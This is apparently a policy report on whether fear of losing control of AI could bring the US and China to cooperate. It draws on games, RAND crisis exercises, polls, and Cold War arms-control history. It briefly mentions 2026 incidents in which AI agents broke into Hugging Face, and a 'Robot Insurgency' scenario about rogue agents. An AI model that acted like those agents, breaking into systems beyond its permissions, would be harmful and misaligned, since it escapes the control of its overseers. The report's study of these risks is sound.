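The most successful groups had information that Washington and Beijing lack. In the ten-round climate games of Tavoni and Hurlstone and their colleagues, players learned after every round exactly how much each other player had given. An early contribution from a rich player could reassure the group because everyone saw it and nobody could fake it. Even the players in the AI race game saw their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. Success rates of seven or nine in ten are therefore probably too optimistic for an agreement whose violations can be hidden.

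The effect of the small stakes is harder to judge. People may take risks with €40 that they would never take with a country, so the experiments may understate how much fear encourages cooperation. But the players also had to give up only a few euros to cooperate, while a government might have to give up a lead it considers vital to its security. In the climate games, a player who contributed too little also gained no power over the others. The experiments therefore leave out the fear of being dominated, which is the main reason a frightened government might race.

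Governments also differ from individuals because they have to satisfy voters, rival ministries and companies. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski 2015) came a little closer to these conditions by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Games in which experts play national leaders come closer still, but the players don't have to live with the results.

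## Simulated crises, expert assessments and surveys

In the game Intelligence Rising, players take the part of national leaders. It grew out of a role-playing exercise that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what its facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. These games took place before the incidents of 2026, so the players had to imagine AI agents acting like those that later broke into Hugging Face.

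### Rival teams

Four teams compete to develop advanced AI. Two play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Tencent. In the 2019 version, each team takes two policy actions a turn, which can be almost anything, and decides where to direct its AI research. A "technology tree" shows which discoveries depend on which others. All teams commit to their choices before learning the others', and the facilitator then works out the results together. Those results depend partly on each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

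International agreements emerged repeatedly in these games, as did challenges to their robustness, but this doesn't mean that most games ended in cooperation. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks.

Under these rules, an agreement made late in a game would probably be fragile. A team can promise to slow down and, in the same turn, direct its research to a forbidden technology. The other teams find out only after everyone has moved, if they find out at all. Early in the game they still have time to respond, but near the top of the technology tree one turn of cheating may decide the race. This is the last-round problem from the models of repeated play. Diplomacy also competes with a team's other goals, because a treaty uses one of its two policy actions for the turn.

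Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. In principle, a frightening accident could bring rivals together even late in the game, but a crisis could just as easily break an existing agreement.

Intelligence Rising is better evidence of how agreements can fail than of how likely agreements are. One of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players who conclude that racing is dangerous may be learning what the designers already believed. The lessons also come from three senior facilitators who had helped develop the game, although an expert in drawing out people's judgments led the questioning. Milinski and his colleagues varied the danger in their climate game to see how behaviour changed. Running Intelligence Rising with the same rules but different chances of losing control of AI would give better evidence of whether fear makes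 players cooperate.

### Committees in a crisis

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, every participant plays on the American side. They simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and must recommend an American response to a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. According to Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, RAND ran 52 of these two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on them, or roughly 13 players a session. The RAND centre's web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now puts the centre's total number of simulations in the hundreds.

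The scenario closest to a loss of control involves rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written in advance. The United States could build all three without an agreement with China.

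*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) makes similar proposals, including better surveillance for biological threats, monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Some of these could eventually support an agreement, since a government that can monitor dangerous AI is better able to notice a violation. But intelligence work aimed at a rival can also make that rival more suspicious.

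These results fit Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel, in which each country protects itself whatever the other does. They are weaker evidence that frightened officials would not seek an agreement. The exercises are about what the United States should do and how it should prepare, so they naturally produce lists of American capabilities. Every participant also plays an American official. The committee can recommend an offer to Beijing, but there is no rival team, with its own fears and ambitions, to accept it, reject it or cheat.

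A third scenario, "Two Moonshots", concerns the rivalry between the two countries. Predd and colleagues found that participants were more aggressive when they expected a first-mover advantage. Those participants held that expectation before the exercise began, and two hours of play could hardly show whether it was right. Running the exercise hundreds of times would give a more reliable record of what such people believe, but not a more reliable forecast of what AGI would do.

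### What experts think cooperation requires

In a 2025 RAND paper on both countries' incentives, Michael Chase and William Marcellino group the issues under five national-security problems that AGI might create: sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that act on their own, and instability between states. Loss of control belongs mainly to the fourth, so even a government that takes it seriously must still weigh it against the other four.

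Chase and Marcellino think that AGI could raise the risk of conflict and also give the two governments reasons to reduce it. They see a shared interest in avoiding a war that neither country wants but that miscalculation or misunderstanding could start. They write that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. By the logic of the earlier models, the two countries' interests should also overlap on rogue AI agents and on weapons in the hands of non-experts, because both countries could be victims. Their interests overlap least on wonder weapons and the balance of power, where one country's gain may be the other's loss.

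They do not expect these shared interests to produce cooperation by themselves, so they regard the interests as a contributing cause, in the sense used at the start of this report. Cooperation would also take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", which they want to begin immediately. They also ask for a dialogue to keep competition from turning into war, which would be a much smaller commitment than a limit on development.

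The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. CNAS (2026) expects rivalry and the need for some coordination to remain in tension, and advises American policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing either unmanaged competition or "unrealistic cooperation". It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it.

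The phases matter because, as in the models of repeated play, an agreement that both countries can keep while AGI is distant may fail once one of them is close to it. CNAS adds that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives without a distinct event that others can observe. An agreement meant to tighten as AGI approached would then have no clear trigger, and each government might suspect that the other had already entered the next phase.

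Other experts want to make the race less dangerous without slowing it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race poses serious risks to American security. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They draw on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and say explicitly that they do not propose restricting the pace of progress.

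Resilience could still encourage restraint. In RAND's model of a single decision, a better outcome for the country that finishes second cut the gain from racing to 8 points, less than the danger of 10. But if resilience also cut the danger to 6, racing would again be the better choice. Whether resilience helps an agreement therefore depends on whether it reduces the fear of losing the race more than the fear of the race itself.

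These American assessments are not fully independent of one another. RAND employs several of the people who wrote them, produced the model of a single decision, and runs the crisis exercises. Its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, jointly commissioned the essays in Kreps and colleagues. That collection's summary starts from the expectation that the race will intensify. Experts who read each other's work and attend the same exercises may agree because they share assumptions, and nobody can yet check those assumptions against a real race to AGI.

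American and Chinese experts also meet in unofficial talks. The participant who wrote for Tsinghua CISS says the talks covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of terms, and that people on both sides increasingly think some risks are too large for one country to handle. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to join such talks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what officials who stay away think.

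### Whether voters would accept restraint

American voters say they would accept some economic loss for safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* includes a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority overall, and in each party, preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In a later survey, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when warned that it might give up an advantage to China.

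In the March survey, a majority of the same voters also supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's development. People can consistently support both safety rules and keeping the lead if they think modest rules would only narrow it. A limit that stopped the most advanced projects would force them to choose, and a government might fear something worse from such a limit than becoming "less competitive."

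In older polls, the results depended heavily on the question. In 2024, TIME reported polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 83 percent of Americans thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 82 percent preferred slowing its development. But when another advocacy pollster, America's New Majority Project, asked whether Chinese leadership in AI would threaten American safety more than rapid development at home would, more people agreed than disagreed. The pollster concluded that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, although supporters of rapid development were still a minority.

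Fear of China may not depend much on what people know about AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, people who said they were more familiar with AI were more likely to consider American leadership vital, after allowing for sex, education and age. They were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from general attitudes to competition with China. If so, teaching voters about the dangers of AI might increase their fear of losing control of it without reducing their fear of China.

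These questions ask whether Americans would accept limits that might help China. They don't offer a deal in which China accepts the same limits and inspectors can check that it has. A survey experiment could do this by randomly giving each respondent one of three descriptions of China and then asking whether the United States should accept a limit. The models suggest three kinds of voter, who would answer differently:

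| What respondents learn about China | Sees a prisoner's dilemma | Sees an assurance game | Wants restraint regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will race | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| It promises restraint, but nobody can check | Oppose | Depends on trust | Support |
| Inspectors confirm its restraint | Oppose | Support | Support |

The Change Research majority most resembles the last column, at least for modest rules. People whose support weakens when they hear about China could belong in either of the other two columns. Only the bottom row would distinguish between those two groups, and it is also the most important row for an agreement with verification.

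Two academic surveys come closer to measuring this effect but don't isolate it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, statements such as "I support a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. A global ban would cover China too, but the statement doesn't mention checking compliance. The researchers also averaged the answer with two others, on banning AI smarter than humans and on a global ban on sentient machines, so the combined score cannot show how much reciprocity matters.

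*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. This is relevant to verification because a country that admits foreign inspectors gives up some control. But the question is about global problems in general, and someone might give up some sovereignty to an international climate body and still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

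Leaders also have considerable freedom to ignore their supporters. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in late June, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, and found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered being the leader in AI important. Trump, a Republican, has taken a much firmer position than this bare majority of his party requires, declaring that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Because many voters want both stricter rules and a lead over China, a president could claim public support for either limiting AI or racing China to develop it.

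Evidence about Chinese opinion is harder to apply. In 2024 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a survey of students at elite Chinese universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and about 7 percent disagreed. Nearly 91 percent supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model used in social services. These answers do not show whether the students thought China should slow its most advanced work, or whether their view would change if the United States slowed down too. Even if they did, student opinion would be an uncertain guide to Chinese policy, because China's leaders do not face competitive national elections.

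## The nuclear record: the 1963 hotline and the partial test ban

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and surrounded the island with warships. Nuclear war looked possible until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and within ten months they had made two agreements. The first set up a hotline between their capitals, which required very little of either. The second, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, restricted how they could develop nuclear weapons, so it is the closer parallel to a limit on AI development.

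### Slow messages and the hotline

On 26 October, Khrushchev (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, compared the crisis to a knot in a rope: "the more the two of us pull, the tighter that knot will be tied". A messenger delivered his letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), and the embassy had to translate it and telegraph it home. According to a note on the copy published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), it arrived at the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after reaching the embassy.

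The next day, President John F. Kennedy's advisers noticed that the letter contradicted a message from Khrushchev to the head of the United Nations, and they had to check which he had sent first. Both sides improvised. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports that the president's brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. On 28 October Khrushchev broadcast his answer by radio, and Kennedy replied before the official text had arrived (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

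The idea of a hotline predated the crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between leaders in April 1962, as part of a draft treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, but only as part of its own disarmament programme. In December, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States suggested agreeing on a communications link separately, and the two sides signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The crisis probably kept this modest proposal from stalling along with the two disarmament plans.

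The 1963 memorandum of understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for a telegraph line from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the other with the coding tapes for its messages, so neither had to share its ordinary codes. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

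The hotline required no inspectors, because each government would soon notice if the other stopped answering. It also required no trust, since neither side had to believe the other's messages or give up a weapon. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step" and hoped that broader ones would follow.

During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean so that the Soviet Union would not misunderstand them. The Soviet Union could compare the explanation with what the ships did next. The two governments used the hotline again during the 1973 war and modernised it three times between 1971 and 1988.

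Two later agreements were similar. In 1971 the two governments agreed on measures against accidental nuclear war, which included warning each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. This is perhaps the closest Cold War parallel to the AI incident channel. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, they promised that their navies would avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks on each other's ships, and captains could see whether the other side was complying.

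### The dispute over inspections

A ban on nuclear tests was much harder to agree on, since a country that tested in secret could improve its weapons while its rival kept to the ban. Yet the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Their informal moratorium began in late 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed two weeks later.

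The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to keep its advantage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a summary of one volume of the US government's published diplomatic records. The moratorium therefore shows that rivals can hold back for a while without verification, but that a freeze appeals less to the side that is behind. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a history with declassified documents, William Burr and Hector Montford count more than 200 tests by the two countries in 1961 and 1962.

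Underground tests were the main obstacle to a treaty. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of tremors that remained ambiguous.

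The two sides then argued for years about how many visits to allow.

| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Up to 20 | 3, then none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 in public, 5 in private | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number named | None |

A misunderstanding made matters worse. Khrushchev thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections, and believed he was meeting that offer. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. In April 1963 the West proposed a different formula of about 30 inspections over seven years, according to the newspaper story *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past). That would have averaged slightly more than four a year.

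Even this small gap affected the odds of catching a cheater. American officials had arrived at 20 inspections by planning to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, 20 inspections would have given them a 67 percent chance of catching a country that carried out five secret tests in a year. The chance would have been 34 percent with eight inspections and 14 percent with three.

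Real inspectors would have done better than this because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites. There were also fewer ambiguous tremors than the Americans had thought. In 1959 the United States had announced that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts believed, partly because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that no one discovered the error for several years.

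Khrushchev objected mainly to the inspectors. He told the British ambassador that the scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he gave another reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This illustrates the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection detailed enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state vulnerable.

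Khrushchev's suspicion of inspections had some basis, since President Dwight Eisenhower had valued them partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site. When Western negotiators raised such safeguards again in July 1963, Khrushchev compared them to a cat's promise not to eat the bacon.

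American politics also left little room for compromise. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the United States would face more risk without a test ban than with an imperfectly verified one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, thought such a treaty would invite cheating, and their opposition could have defeated it in the Senate. A secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, since published as *Comprehensive Test Ban*, concluded that the disagreement over verifying an underground ban had made a comprehensive treaty impossible in 1963. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who the inspectors should be and which tremors would justify a visit.

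### A treaty limited to what both sides could detect

The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides agreed that their existing systems could adequately detect a violation, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Such systems are called national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools that need no access to the other side's territory. When the Soviet Union ended the moratorium in 1961, American acoustic sensors identified its first explosion almost immediately.

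The treaty's details follow the same principle. It does prohibit an underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, where other countries can detect it. It also covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because nobody could reliably distinguish them from weapons tests without further controls.

The negotiators finished in ten days because they had no inspection quota to settle. Each government could check whether the other was testing in the three banned environments, so it didn't have to rely on promises. Hidden underground tests weren't a worry because both governments were free to test underground. McNamara had pointed out this advantage a year earlier. The treaty also allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

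The treaty limited weapons development even though the two hostile governments didn't trust each other. They could verify compliance from the start, and they limited only what they could verify. A similar agreement on AI would cover only what each country could observe from outside, and the most worrying research might continue beyond the agreement's limits.

### Fear and the other causes

The leaders themselves linked the treaty to the crisis. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy answered that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger". On 19 December Khrushchev told Kennedy that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests.

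Both also changed their positions. Khrushchev, who had refused all inspections, now accepted two or three a year, though he wrote in January that he still considered them unnecessary and was agreeing only to reach a settlement. The United States lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, although better methods of detecting tests made that concession easier. Fear may have helped to narrow the gap, but three months after the Cuban missile crisis the two sides still had not agreed on a number, even though Kennedy was privately willing to accept five.

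The timing weakens the case that the Cuban missile crisis caused the treaty. The United States and Britain had offered a ban on tests in the same three environments, without inspections, on 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis. The Soviet Union rejected it. Khrushchev kept rejecting the idea until late spring 1963 and accepted it publicly only on 2 July. The final text was the August 1962 draft, except that the negotiators dropped an exception for peaceful explosions and revised the withdrawal clause.

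Khrushchev may have been afraid and still refused, because he was holding out for a ban on all tests. Fear may also have influenced the leaders slowly, through the private letters they exchanged that spring and Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June 1963. But the crisis alone can't explain why Khrushchev accepted in July what he had refused in the winter.

Khrushchev's quarrel with China may best explain why he agreed to the partial test ban. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties were holding bitter talks in Moscow during the test-ban negotiations there. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as uncooperative on a highly emotional subject. After the talks, he told reporters that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese that coexistence with the West could "produce some results", according to *Harriman Nuclear Test Ban Received in Moscow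 With Real Rejoicing* (1963). The Central Intelligence Agency also listed opposition to China among Khrushchev's likely motives, along with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and easing tension in Europe so that he could cut defence spending.

Kennedy also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". He worried most about China, while the Soviet Union worried about West Germany. Their shared fear was of other countries, and a treaty that made it harder for newcomers to develop weapons required little sacrifice from the two leading powers.

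Public alarm over radioactive fallout had been building since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew later died. The UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on nuclear testing, and the treaty's preamble lists ending radioactive contamination as an aim. Fallout helps to explain why governments wanted to ban atmospheric tests in particular, but it can't explain why they succeeded in 1963, since the public had already been alarmed for nine years.

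The evidence is consistent with fear having contributed to the test ban. The dangers of war and fallout kept leaders negotiating through years of failure, and the split with China gave Khrushchev a reason to settle. But every version of the treaty that depended on inspectors failed, before and after the crisis. The case that fear was decisive is stronger for the hotline, because the United States proposed it separately within weeks of the crisis and no competing motive stands out like the split with China. Still, both governments had wanted something similar before they were badly frightened.

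### Testing moves underground

When the negotiators had finished, Khrushchev warned that the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race" (*Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*, 1963). In August 1963 the United States began preparing for more powerful underground tests, and both arsenals kept growing, the Soviet one into the 1980s. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped both powers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

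The partial test ban didn't stop China, the country Kennedy had worried about most. China refused to sign, exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere by 1980. France also refused, and held 50 such tests in the Pacific.

The United States still guarded against Soviet violations afterwards. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised to continue underground tests and improve the country's monitoring of the treaty. Until 1993, the United States also kept laboratories, ships and aircraft ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. This gave the Soviet Union another reason to comply, since the United States could have answered a violation quickly.

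Both countries nevertheless carried out underground tests that leaked radioactive material across borders, possibly in breach of the treaty. They mostly dealt with these cases quietly, without criticizing each other in public, as the National Security Archive (2013) found in declassified documents. Each side could safely be lenient, because a leaking test gave the other no military advantage that it couldn't match with its own underground tests.

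## The nuclear record: why the 1972 ABM Treaty was concluded

Both nuclear arsenals kept growing after the 1963 test ban, and within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union were also competing to develop missiles that could shoot down the other's missiles. They gave up most of these defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty is a harder test of whether fear can produce cooperation than the hotline was, because a country that secretly defended itself while its rival stayed exposed might have gained a great deal. There are at least seven explanations for the treaty, and several have little to do with shared fear, although at first it looks like the work of two frightened governments limiting a dangerous technology.

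### How defences can feed an arms race

An ABM system is designed to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. Its radars track the warheads and guide interceptor missiles towards them. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) explains that the interceptors of the time carried nuclear weapons that would explode near the warheads' path.

The case against such defences starts from each side's reliance on its ability to retaliate. Suppose a country expects 500 of its warheads to survive a surprise attack, and thinks it can deter the attack if 300 of them would get through. Its rival then installs 400 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. Only 100 would now get through, so the country builds enough new warheads for another 200 to survive. The rival needs another 200 interceptors to be as well protected as before, and the race continues. If a warhead costs less than the interceptor that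 stops it, the side building interceptors also spends more than the side building warheads.

Even a small defence can make striking first more tempting. If a country with 1,000 warheads attacks a rival with 100 interceptors, the interceptors hardly matter. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 of the warheads, its interceptors might stop the remaining 100.

One answer to missile defences was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A country with MIRVs can overwhelm a defence without building more missiles.

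### What the treaty allowed

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned both countries from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. According to the State Department, each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and contain up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.

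The treaty also restricted radars and banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The two governments agreed to discuss limits on any system that used new physical principles, such as lasers, before deploying it.

Each side would check compliance through its own national technical means, such as satellites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* notes that both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide anything from them. A joint commission would handle questions about compliance. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

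A separate Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States with just over 1,050. Neither agreement limited MIRVs, so both countries could keep adding warheads to the missiles they had.

### Seven explanations

The explanations below can all be partly true. They can be told apart where they lead us to expect different things.

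| Explanation | When agreement should come | What it should limit | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides saw that defences made mutual destruction more likely | When both accept this idea | Defences, and other weapons that reward striking first | Both keep the treaty while each can destroy the other |
| Defences were expensive and worked badly | When governments learn this | Systems that neither side wants much | Neither builds all it is allowed to, and one may leave if the technology improves |
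| The US Congress opposed ABMs | After Congress turns against them | Anything beyond what Congress will fund | Limits tighten if Congress refuses more money |
| Moscow feared American technology | When the American programme looks serious | Systems in which the United States leads | Moscow defends the treaty |
| Each side sought an advantage | When each expects to lose part of the race | Only the parts that one side expects to lose | The race continues elsewhere, and a side leaves when the treaty stops helping it |
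| Leaders wanted détente (a relaxation of tension) and the credit for it | Before summits and elections | Whatever negotiators can finish in time | The treaty weakens when relations do |
| Satellites made cheating visible | Once satellites can find launchers and radars | Large, fixed objects | Each side checks the other without inspectors |

### An idea about vulnerability

The first explanation comes closest to the claim that fear is enough. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article, *The emergence of cooperation*, that a community of American scientists and strategists created the ideas behind nuclear arms control, persuaded their own government, and then passed the ideas to the Soviet Union. In his account, danger led to cooperation only after experts had explained why building defences would increase the danger.

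In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had proposed limits on defences as well as offensive weapons to Soviet leaders. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises the conversations. On the first morning Kosygin said that offensive weapons, not ABMs, were the real cause of tension. Over lunch McNamara, still the US defence secretary, urged limits on both kinds of weapon. Kosygin said he would agree if the two governments considered the whole arms race, both offensive and defensive. But that afternoon he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defences, and two days later he wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first.

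Kosygin's government had heard the argument. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), given to NATO that March, mentions that Soviet officials and scholars had met it at the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists talked unofficially, and had understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. In August Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, hinted to an American official that the question had caused long debate in Moscow, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive (1967).

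By November 1969, when formal talks opened in Helsinki, the Soviet position had changed. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called an ABM race a threat to "equal security" and did not rule out a complete ban. Burr reports that Semenov warned that even a thin defence might grow into one that helped a country strike first. On 30 November 1971 his delegation proposed banning the defence of a country's whole territory. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, took this as evidence that Moscow had accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. Smith's message about the proposal is in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

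These changes fit Adler's account. American forces could already destroy the Soviet Union in 1967, when Kosygin resisted, so the change by 1969 may have been in how the Soviets understood the danger. But Smith strongly favoured a ban on ABMs, so he had reason to read the Soviet proposal hopefully. His delegation suspected the Soviet Union might have designed the proposal to head off American limits on radars and future systems.

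The explanation fits the White House less well. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. In the memo, also released by the National Security Archive, he warned that the prospect of heavier retaliation might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Kissinger understood mutual vulnerability but wanted to reduce it. After the summit Nixon told Congress that the agreements reduced fear on both sides, but Cameron (2020) points out in *What History Can Teach* that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about them.

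So the theory had more influence on Smith, the State Department and the scientists who testified against the American system than on the two leaders, who did not conclude the treaty out of a shared belief in it. The theory mattered most where those officials and scientists could persuade Congress.

### Weak defences and a doubtful Congress

Many experts doubted that an ABM system would work. Attackers could release decoys that radars could not tell from warheads, or send more warheads than there were interceptors. In 1965 a panel of the president's scientific advisers recommended against an early American design. In 1970 the panel criticised that design's successor, Safeguard, which Nixon had announced the year before to protect missile fields and to stop small or accidental attacks. A year later Kissinger's staff estimated that four Safeguard sites would let only about ten more American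 missiles survive a severe Soviet attack.

American intelligence analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it too recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors. The American air force planned such an attack. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American war plans opened with massive strikes on Soviet ABM sites, both before and after the treaty.

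If defences worked badly, neither side gave up much by limiting them. In the RAND model's terms, the gain from racing was small, so even a modest fear could outweigh it. But the White House kept Safeguard after its advisers criticised it. Kissinger wanted the spending to continue even if the programme was flawed, partly so that he could trade it for Soviet concessions, and complained of the scientific advisers that "we must get PSAC out of strategy".

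Congress was harder for Nixon to ignore. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Cameron sees the vote as part of a wider revolt, set off by the Vietnam War, against the military containment of communism. Nixon had wanted Safeguard as leverage to stop the Soviet missile build-up, but the vote showed how hard it would be to launch any new nuclear programme if the talks failed. Cameron concludes that Nixon thought the 1972 agreements gave too much away but were the best he could get.

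Nixon had planned 12 sites. The negotiations show how far his choices narrowed.

| Date | American proposal | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | One site each, around the capital | Accepted in principle |
| March 1971 | Four sites at American missile fields, one site at Moscow | One capital site each |
| September 1971 | Either a capital site or two missile-field sites | One capital site and one missile-field site each |

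Kissinger had apparently expected Moscow to reject the April 1970 offer, which would have helped him ask Congress for more sites. Moscow quickly accepted it instead, and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, worried that if the news leaked, Congress would be even less willing to pay for Safeguard. In March 1971 the United States began trying to back away from its own proposal, and the two delegations argued over the number of sites for most of a year. When the Americans suggested four American sites to one Soviet site, a Soviet delegate questioned this sharply, and the others wondered why the United States would not keep to what both sides had largely agreed.

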